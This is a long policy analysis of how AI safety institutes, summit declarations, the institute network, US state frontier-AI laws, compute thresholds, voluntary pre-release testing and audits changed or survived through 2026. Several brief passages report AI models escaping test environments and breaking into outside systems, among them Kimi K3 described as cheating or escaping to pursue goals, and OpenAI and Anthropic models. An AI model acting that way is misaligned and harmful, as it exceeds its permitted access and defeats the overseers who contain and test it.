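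The British government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and more on national security. A minister repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a peer that July (Twycross, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

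Britain's security reason for refusing to sign in Paris is plausible, since Peter Kyle put "security" in the British institute's name three days after the summit closed. Its complaint that the text was vague is weaker, because a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete commitments according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The United States also refused the Paris text and accepted the New Delhi one, so a wish to stay close to Washington would explain both British decisions, although Downing Street denied this motive at the time.

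The New Delhi summit was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Its seven pillars include access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills, and security and trust (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The number of endorsers of the summit's declaration later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. One such hazard occurred five months later, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

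More countries signed the summit texts as the commitments in them became weaker. The hosts partly intended this, and it had advantages, since most governments will never test a frontier model but all of them have an interest in who gets to use AI and on what terms. The disadvantage was that leaders did not follow up the Seoul pledge on thresholds. Because the next host wrote a different text, no government had to announce that it was abandoning the pledge.

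### The network and its new name

The network began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), in which ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition" to develop a network of institutes. They promised very little, listing only steps that cooperation "may include", such as exchanging tests and sharing information about models. They could move quickly because several institutes already existed. The Atlantic Council (2024) counted four founded since Bletchley, in Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, as well as the EU's AI Office. Some had already made bilateral agreements, including the British and American institutes in April 2024.

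The institutes launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, exactly six months after the Seoul statement. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join as separate members. The American institute became the first chair, two weeks after Trump won the election.

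American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint test, which examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered the model's general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent answers to questions about a text it had been given. The main purpose was to learn about the tests themselves. Small differences in how two institutes phrase questions or set up the model can be enough to give them different scores on the same test, and then neither can rely on the other's results. Later exercises extended the work to more languages and to AI agents.

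The network had no budget of its own. At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, but as separate grants rather than a common fund. The American commitment to the subject ended seven months later, when Howard Lutnick left it off the American centre's list of tasks, and the other members had no way to object.

The network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government announced it on 9 December. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator. The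 trade publication MLex instead highlighted the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

The official reason does not explain why "safety" was dropped, because measuring advanced models is a large part of making them safe. The simplest explanation is that the old name no longer described the network's two most prominent members, which had both been renamed without the word earlier that year. A network of "safety institutes" would have been awkward for an American administration whose allies in Congress called the idea alarmist, and a neutral technical name made it easier for the Americans to stay in the network.

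This was not clearly a reversal, because the same ten members remained and the announcement did not list any work that they would stop. But it described a narrower focus on the science of testing, whereas the founders had also planned to develop common guidance and include more countries in the work. Before the New Delhi summit, members discussed where they agreed on evaluation methods (UK AISI, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). They met again in Seoul in 2026 and issued a document on best practice (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*).

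### Institutes in five other countries

If the turn against "safety" had been general, institutes elsewhere should have changed too.

| Country | Founded | Host | Legal basis | Known change of name or mission by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | Government decision | None |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre | None |
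| Canada | November 2024 | The federal industry department | Ministerial decision | None |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | Government decision, then a statute in force from January 2026 | None |
| India | January 2025 (announced) | The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that works through universities and other partners | Ministerial decision | None |

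All five kept "safety" in their names, while the British and American institutes and the network dropped it. Most of the five had the same weak legal basis as the British institute, so a weak basis allows such changes but doesn't make them likely. A change of government doesn't explain the difference either. South Korea's presidency passed to the main rival party in June 2025, and by that October Japan had its third prime minister in little over a year, but both countries kept their institutes.

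Politics is a better explanation. In the United States, opponents had attacked the institute as a product of the previous president. In Britain, ministers wanted to stress security while the American government was hostile to talk of safety. The institutes in the other five countries were less prominent, and few of the leading AI companies are based there, so their names mattered less. Comparing names can prove only a limited amount, because a body can keep its name while its staff or influence shrinks.

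South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, a month after the country's AI safety institute opened. The law includes an article on the institute, as Britain had promised to do for its own. The article allows but does not require the science minister to operate such an institute, so a later minister could probably close it without a new law, although closing it would be harder to defend now that its purpose is in law.

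### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes had examined models together from the start. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, put this cooperation to the test in July 2026, after both institutes had been renamed.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. After that, anyone would be able to download a copy, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and nobody would be able to recall it. The UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the release of the weights as upcoming, so the two bodies had at most 11 days to test the model, agree on the results and publish them. Before anyone could remove the safeguards,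 the two bodies had therefore already reported that these did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks.

In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. The incident makes the earlier warning look justified. The researcher who reported it said the model is very good at pursuing a goal by any means and lacks the guardrails to prevent it from cheating or escaping.

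The two governments did this within weeks of the reported halt to the American centre's publications, and in the same month that its director resigned. Shared methods and staff who know each other seem to have mattered more than what the two institutes are called. Yet Kimi K3 was a politically easy case, because London and Washington both had reason to publicise the dangers of a Chinese model. The joint tests of 2024 had covered American companies' products. A joint report that embarrassed a leading American developer would be much stronger evidence that the cooperation does not depend on politics.

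### The United Nations route

The UN moved more slowly but included almost every country. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, agreeing to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly settled the terms in a resolution in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. That was 17 months after the agreement, compared with six months for the network and a week for the British institute.

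The panel summarises evidence on AI's opportunities and risks but does not recommend particular policies, and its remit excludes military uses. It cannot test unreleased models. The resolution scheduled the first two sessions of the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

When India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global compact on AI in November 2025, the American government had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control of AI, according to Deccan Herald's *G20 summit PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand*. American opposition will limit the panel's influence, since most of the leading developers are American. But it could not prevent the panel's creation, and a future American president cannot abolish the panel by decree. Its slower founding protects it from closure by any single government, a protection the faster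 bodies lack.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised that China would cooperate with Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) noted that observers saw the organization as a rival to American-led efforts.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain will try to bring these camps together when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles for a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026. Under these principles, people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The Prime Minister's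 Office promised in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) that the British institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

The proposal is at an early stage. Burnham told MPs that the principles were meant to "start the conversation", according to the transcript Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside AI companies, and said that people in the industry had told the government that intervention was needed. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026), which leaves almost exactly a year to agree a text.

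On 2 September 2026, under the American presidency, G20 members agreed *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth. All members, including China and Russia, backed the compact's light-touch approach to regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). A White House official had said that the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to*, 2026).

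The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block a text it disliked. Burnham may avoid the dispute over new bodies, because existing institutes could do the independent checks, and he has offered other countries the British institute's help. He also took care to call his principles "guardrails", which he said was President Trump's phrase. A smaller coalition is another possibility. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. A coalition could agree on stricter terms than the whole G20, but without the United States and China it would cover few of the important companies.

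### What would bind a future government

None of the summit texts is legally binding. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) asked national ambassadors to approve the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"). The Seoul statement and the network are also non-binding, and the network's members can leave whenever they like. The Manchester Compact would probably be non-binding too, since G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, and turning one into law would require a separate treaty or national legislation.

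The nearest thing to a binding commitment came from outside the summits. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature. Britain, the United States and the EU signed it that day. It requires governments to ensure that AI is used in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it leaves them wide discretion over private companies and largely exempts national security and research. A country must ratify the convention before these duties apply to it, and can still withdraw afterwards by giving notice.

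## Thresholds, testing and company frameworks that outlived the bodies behind them

At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they assess and limit the dangers of their most capable models. The summit texts bound no government, but three American states have since made this promise law. Two other early choices have outlasted the orders and officials that introduced them: using training compute to decide which models a law covers, and testing models before release with the developer's consent. These methods may be harder to change than the organisations that use them.

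### How a stopgap number reached three states

President Biden's 2023 order set a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the commerce secretary had not replaced when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order also required the secretary to update the replacement regularly, according to the Federal Register. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

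The bill New York's legislature passed that June, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. It would have required developers to describe how they tested whether running a model with more computing power made it more dangerous. California's SB 53, which became law in September, has neither provision, as the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. New York's legislators dropped both when they amended their law to match California's.

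| Clause | Biden's order (2023) | New York bill as passed (2025) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York law as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Lower threshold | 10²³ for biological models | Over $5 million in computing costs for models distilled from a frontier model | None | None |
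| Fine-tuning and other later training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts towards the total | Counts towards the total |
| Computing at run time | Not mentioned | Developers must describe tests of its effect on risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who can change the number | The commerce secretary | The legislature | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's technology department | The legislature, with yearly advice from the office that administers the law |

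The New York State Senate (2026) repeated California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word in the amending bill. It also repeated much of the preamble, including the claim that the state is "leading the world" in AI and the hope that AI will help forecast wildfires. It left out California's warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

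Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

### Why lawmakers chose compute, and what has weakened it

Training compute has practical advantages over any direct measure of danger. It is easy to quantify and hard to hide, and only a few manufacturers make the chips it requires, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains. Before training begins, developers also know roughly how much compute they will use, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. And for years, larger training runs produced better models fairly predictably.

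That relationship has weakened because models can now also improve by using more computation when they run. A model may reason at length before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier EU example took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. A hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each would together take 1.4 × 10¹⁸, ten thousand times as many, and may solve a problem that the short answer gets wrong. Under the state laws, the model's total is still 6.3 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth of the threshold.

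*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers directly might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or samples more answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a gap that large would put some very capable models far below the threshold. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are still useful for a first screening but cannot regulate what happens after training.

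This objection had a good reply in early 2025. Many techniques for using more computing at run time stopped helping after a certain point, so an old model given 100,000 times the usual computing power could not make good use of most of it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) made this point but still argued that run-time computing threatened the whole approach. It proposed keeping the 10²⁶ threshold for most models and applying a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, to models that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning. No state has adopted this proposal. California and New York do count reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used to teach models to reason, but they count it toward the same 10²⁶ threshold.

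Distillation weakens the proxy too, because it lets a small model keep much of a large one's ability at a fraction of the training cost, and the state laws do not clearly count the large model's compute towards the small model's total. The threshold is also becoming less selective. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

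The state laws limit some of the damage by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small laboratory that crosses the 10²⁶ threshold in 2030 will therefore have only light duties. The revenue test does not address the opposite error, in which a highly capable model from a laboratory of any size stays below the threshold.

Companies could adapt easily to a new number, since they would only have to compare the same count with a different figure. Coordinating the change among states would be harder. If one state changed its definition alone, it would lose the uniformity that New York gave up parts of its own bill to get. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definitions, but the final law provides only for yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to the California State Assembly's analysis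 of the bill.

California's law also requires the technology department, in making its recommendations, to consider the thresholds in other laws and whether a definition is simple, can be verified by outsiders, and can be applied by developers before they train or release a model. These criteria are sensible, but they favour compute over capability tests, which are complicated and come after training.

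Even officials who could change a threshold without a new law, such as those in the EU, have not done so. The clearest departure so far is the classified test of cyber capabilities in Trump's June 2026 order, which imposes no duties on developers.

### Testing with the developer's consent

The agreements that companies made with governments at Bletchley in 2023, and with the American institute in 2024, set a pattern for government testing that survived a change of president, the reshaping of the American institute and the removal or departure of several directors. Lutnick's department could have ended the American agreements but, Axios reported, renewed them and added three more companies. The terms still favour developers, who decide how early to hand over a model and can launch it whatever the testers find.

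No British, American or EU law requires developers to submit every new frontier model to a government tester before release. The EU comes closest. It requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and the Commission can demand access to those models when it enforces the rules. The EU's code of practice also expects signatories to use independent evaluators in many cases. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside testers and to report how far those testers were involved with each new model, so a company that involved them very little could comply by reporting that.

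Testing in the United States may be less voluntary in practice than it is formally. The administration delayed one OpenAI model in 2026 before approving it, and imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Regardless of the terms of its testing agreement, a company that knows the White House can obstruct its launch has a strong reason to cooperate with the government's testers.

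The evaluators, computers and software that governments have built up make testing hard to abandon, but they would be just as useful if testing became compulsory. Testing stays voluntary because companies prefer it that way and because ministers, as in Britain, can point to the success of voluntary testing when someone asks for a law.

### Bills to make testing compulsory

Three American bills would end the reliance on consent. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who tests the models and how much the government decides.

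The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the American centre could limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities. Such powers would be a notable change for the centre, since the bill to write it into law rules out any power to regulate. The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

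Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations rather than the government to check models. Neither bill would override stronger state laws, although federal bills earlier in the year had tried to.

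Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September. Congress had passed none of these proposals by 6 December, but they show that the voluntary arrangement could still change. Most would keep the testing but change who can refuse it.

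### From the Seoul pledge to state law

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those that had not already published their safety frameworks agreed to do so before the Paris summit in February 2025, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined later.

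California's legislators cited this kind of voluntary practice as a reason for SB 53. They found that the major developers already published frameworks, but not all reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can enforce.

A large developer in California must now publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year and avoid materially false statements about it. New York's law will require almost the same from January 2027, but the framework must be detailed, and the state can add reporting requirements by regulation. Illinois will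 require a framework from 2028. The EU's code of practice also requires companies with the most powerful models to write a framework and give it to the AI Office.

New York dropped its planned ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, so the strictest part of the Seoul pledge did not become state law. Under the present laws, companies mostly set their own limits. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the state can fine the company for releasing one. But the company can weaken the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

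This is the main objection of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September. They asked Congress to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards, arguing that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. Company frameworks do have advantages, since developers understand their own systems best and can update a framework faster than a legislature can amend a law. But developers also have a financial interest in keeping their limits loose, so this flexibility is safe only if someone outside the company checks how they use it.

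Frameworks are probably the most entrenched of the three methods. Companies have staff who write them and procedures that depend on them, and one document can help meet the requirements of several laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* noted that New York's alignment with California might make compliance easier for large developers. An Illinois General Assembly bill would go further and treat some developers as compliant if they agreed to follow the EU's code requirements. As legislators create more of these links, each law depends more on the others staying as they are.

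### Independent audits

Outside audits would address the weakness of letting companies check their own work, but legislators have repeatedly removed requirements for them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that both New York and California did so. Illinois adopted annual audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains cover developers' compliance. These audits check whether a company follows the law and its own framework, not whether a model is dangerous.

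The White House then took up the idea without a law. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force agreed on deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) confirms that the accord itself is nonbinding. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December and meet deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

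If companies meet the first deadline, they will have auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins. This could make the requirement easier to introduce, as voluntary frameworks did for SB 53. But the auditors could depend on the goodwill of the companies that pay them, and those companies could argue that having auditors already makes a law unnecessary.

### Hardened defaults or the best tools available

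Proven success cannot explain why legislators copied the threshold. New York's amending bill appeared on 8 January 2026, one week after SB 53 took effect, which was too soon to know how well California's definition worked. The reporting duties in Biden's order had never produced a finished rule either.

The case for testing is better, because government testers have found vulnerabilities that developers then acknowledged in their safety documents. The frameworks have a mixed record. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already published theirs when their models broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. That gives little reason to copy the frameworks unchanged, though it does not prove them useless, since nobody can count the incidents they prevented.

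A lack of alternatives explains more, especially in 2023, when governments had few evaluators and no agreed tests of dangerous capabilities, while anyone could count the operations used in training. This explanation was weaker by 2025, because New York's legislature had passed a broader definition. That definition might have been hard to enforce, since a state would have to show that one model had been trained on another's outputs. New York dropped it to follow California before trying to enforce it.

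This is close to what Pierson's theory predicts, that the benefit of doing what others do can outweigh the merits of the choice itself. But the number is still far from locked in, because three legislatures could change it, Congress could override them, and Illinois has shown that a state can copy most of a law and add a demanding requirement. California's technology department must deliver its first recommendations on the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. If it advised replacing 10²⁶ and legislators kept the number only because other states used it, that would be much stronger evidence of entrenchment than the copying so far.

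## Whether speed, legal basis or politics explains the reversals

The compute threshold and voluntary testing lasted, but governments changed most of the bodies and laws that first used them. The table below compares eight cases by the number of months from start to first change. A body's start date is its opening or the appointment of its first director, and a law's is its signature or, in the EU, its entry into force.

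| Case | Months from proposal to existence | Legal basis | Months to first change | What changed | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | 8 | Ministerial decision | 15 | Name and mission, later its department | Testing, publications and a larger staff |
| American institute | 3 | Ministerial decision | 16 | Name and mission, later publications | Voluntary testing, now with five companies |
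| Reporting duties in Biden's order | 0, but the detailed rules never followed | Executive order | 15 | Existence | The 10²⁶ threshold, in state laws |
| EU general-purpose chapter | 8 | EU regulation | None after 28 | Nothing that counts as a reversal | All the duties, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU high-risk rules | 39 | EU regulation | 24 | Powers, through later start dates | Most of the duties, from December 2027 |
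| Colorado AI Act | 1 | Statute | 15 | Powers, through a delay and then a replacement | Notice, correction and human review, from January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | 3 | Statute | None after 14 | Nothing | All the main duties |
| International network | 6 | Non-binding statement | 12 | Name, with a narrower stated purpose | The same ten members, and joint work on testing |

Some of the start dates are debatable. The EU chapter's eight months are counted from the Council draft of November 2023. If the count starts at Parliament's vote that June, the chapter took more than 13 months and was not a fast founding. California's three months are counted from the final report of Governor Newsom's experts, although legislators had already spent 2024 arguing over SB 1047.

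Governments changed six of the eight cases. Five of the changes came in 2025, between 12 and 16 months after founding, and the Commission proposed the sixth that November. Seven of the eight foundings took place within 13 months of each other, so most of these bodies and laws reached a similar age just as Trump returned to office and the EU turned towards competitiveness. It is therefore unclear from these cases alone whether AI bodies are most vulnerable in their second year or whether events in 2025 led to the changes.

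### Four explanations

The table offers little evidence on whether haste made institutions fragile, because it includes only one slow case, the EU's high-risk rules. That case fits the explanation worst, since the rules took 39 months and legislators still postponed them, but did not postpone the hastily drafted general-purpose chapter. Colorado's act is the strongest evidence for the explanation. Legislators passed it in four weeks, and its own sponsor was promising to revise it a month later.

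Haste may still have done indirect harm. For example, it left most of the American institute's staff on probation in early 2025. Founders who want a body within weeks usually have to choose a legal instrument that needs nobody else's consent, so some of the damage that people attribute to speed may come from a weak legal basis.

Biden's reporting duties are the best evidence that a weak legal basis matters, because Trump ended them by signing an order on his first day back in office. Colorado fits this explanation worst, because its law was a statute and still lost its central duty. The British institute also fits poorly, since it gained staff and money even though ministers could close it without a vote.

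Legal basis explains how a change happened better than whether it happened. Lutnick recast the American institute in one announcement. The EU needed eight months and majorities in two institutions to postpone its rules, and Colorado went through two years of failed deals. The slower procedures also helped defenders of the EU and Colorado laws keep some of the duties.

A change of government as the explanation fits the American institute best. Its opponents saw it as Biden's creation, and the new commerce secretary recast it less than five months after Trump's inauguration. Colorado is again the worst fit, because the same governor was in office throughout and the same senator sponsored the original act, the delay and the replacement. Britain doesn't fit well either, because Labour kept the institute it inherited, and Sunak's own government had dropped the taskforce's procurement work before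 the institute opened.

The remaining explanation is that institutions survive if they are useful to security agencies or industry. Testing at the American institute fits this best, especially compared with Biden's reporting duties. Both came from the same administration, had a weak legal basis and faced the same hostile successor. The duties, which would have compelled companies to report, ended at once, while the voluntary testing agreements, which helped officials study cyber and biological threats, grew from two to five. Usefulness also helps explain why Kyle dropped work on bias and Lutnick dropped work with outside researchers, while both kept the tests for cyberattacks and weapons.

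The EU's chapter on general-purpose AI fits this explanation worst, because legislators have not weakened it even though it imposes duties and fines on some of the world's richest companies. The explanation can also become circular, since anything that survives can be described as useful to someone. To avoid this, it needs evidence of usefulness from before the change, such as the 2024 industry campaign to make the American institute permanent.

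Speed therefore explains the least. Usefulness seems to explain best which parts survived, and the change of government in Washington explains when the changes there came. But eight cases are too few to separate four explanations, particularly when the cases influenced one another. The network changed its name after its two most prominent members had changed theirs. Before Lutnick recast the American institute, Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the institute's main official justification. Both EU cases belong to one Act, and legislators decided in a single law which of them to postpone. The whole table may reflect only four or five independent decisions.

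The table also leaves out proposals that never became law, such as SB 1047. This omission matters most for speed, because a slow process may stop weak proposals before anyone has to reverse them. Slowly passed laws would then look sturdier than they are.

### How long government bodies usually last

Researchers have studied the survival of hundreds of ordinary government bodies. The American political scientist Herbert Kaufman started this work with his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that only 15% of the 1923 agencies had disappeared by 1973.

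Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's method favoured durable agencies. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 would have appeared on neither of Kaufman's lists. Lewis instead followed 426 American agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The paper gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

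Three later studies are relevant to the AI cases. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed most of the same agencies to see how the risk changes with age. Boin and colleagues studied 63 "hastily conceived" bodies from the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme against the Great Depression. These bodies are the closest historical parallel to the AI bodies founded in 2023. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, examined 723 British public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers.

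The results depend heavily on how researchers define a reorganised body. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) compares these definitions and concludes that the findings cannot simply be combined.

| Study | Sample | When a reorganised body counts as ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US federal agencies of 1923 | When it no longer has continuous organisational boundaries | 15% by 1973 |
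| Lewis | 426 US agencies created 1946–97 | When its name, location and functions have all changed | 59% by the end of 1997 |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of these, without temporary agencies | When the government's manual lists it as ended and its name, functions, staff and organisation have changed | 57% by the end of 1997 |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 US bodies created 1933–36 | When it merges or splits, but not when only its name and some functions change | 75% by 2007 |
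| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British bodies, 1985–2008 | When the government renames, merges, splits or replaces it | 58% by 2008 |

The British and American institutes have both survived by the rule that Boin and colleagues used, but by Greasley and Hanretty's rule both ended in 2025, when ministers renamed them. Under Lewis's rule, the American institute survived its recasting because it stayed inside NIST. Oddly, the British institute comes closer to counting as ended, even though it lost much less of its mission, because it has changed its name, its department and part of its work, though not all at once.

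Dividing the number of endings by the years of observation makes the samples easier to compare. Lewis observed 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years, or about 3.8% a year. The New Deal bodies ended at about 2.5% a year, and Kaufman's agencies at 0.3%. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) put the average at about 1.5% in a review of several countries in *Organizational Demography*. They divided the share of bodies that ended by the length of each study, which understates the risk to bodies founded partway through.

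### Age, party and haste in the older record

Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of being terminated starts low, rises to a peak and then falls. This contradicts two theories. Earlier political scientists had argued that young agencies are most at risk because they have not yet found allies. Under the other theory, agencies are safest at first and become vulnerable as the coalition behind them breaks up.

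They argue that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events such as scandals and failures. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until the evidence is strong. The worst agencies are closed first, and the risk of closure then falls for those that remain.

The timing of the peak in risk is less certain. It comes at about five years in a simple graph of the data, and between five and twelve in the fitted models. In a year-by-year estimate, the risk was about the same in the second and fifth years. The AI institutes are two or three years old, so they have probably not yet passed the riskiest period.

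Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of termination rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk also roughly doubled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Both conditions applied to the American institute in 2025. If the two effects multiply, as they do in Lewis's model, its risk was about 3.3 times that of a similar agency under divided government and a president from the same party as the one in office at its creation.

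Congress abolished a small expert body in a similar position, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, after Republicans had won control. Congress had created the office in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Republicans presented the abolition as a saving, but many of them resented the office's move into subjects such as health care.

In Britain, by contrast, Greasley and Hanretty found that a change of party had no effect on the survival of public bodies. They had expected it to endanger them, because a British government with a majority faces few obstacles. Regulators lasted longer than other bodies, which they attribute to the damage a government does to its own credibility by abolishing an independent regulator. Labour's decision to keep the AI institute fits their result, although the institute is a unit within a department and lacks that independence.

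Legal basis mattered too, at least in the United States. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Carpenter and Lewis found that a department's own order also gave somewhat better protection than a president's executive order. This matches January 2025, when Biden's order was revoked but the institute created by his commerce secretary remained.

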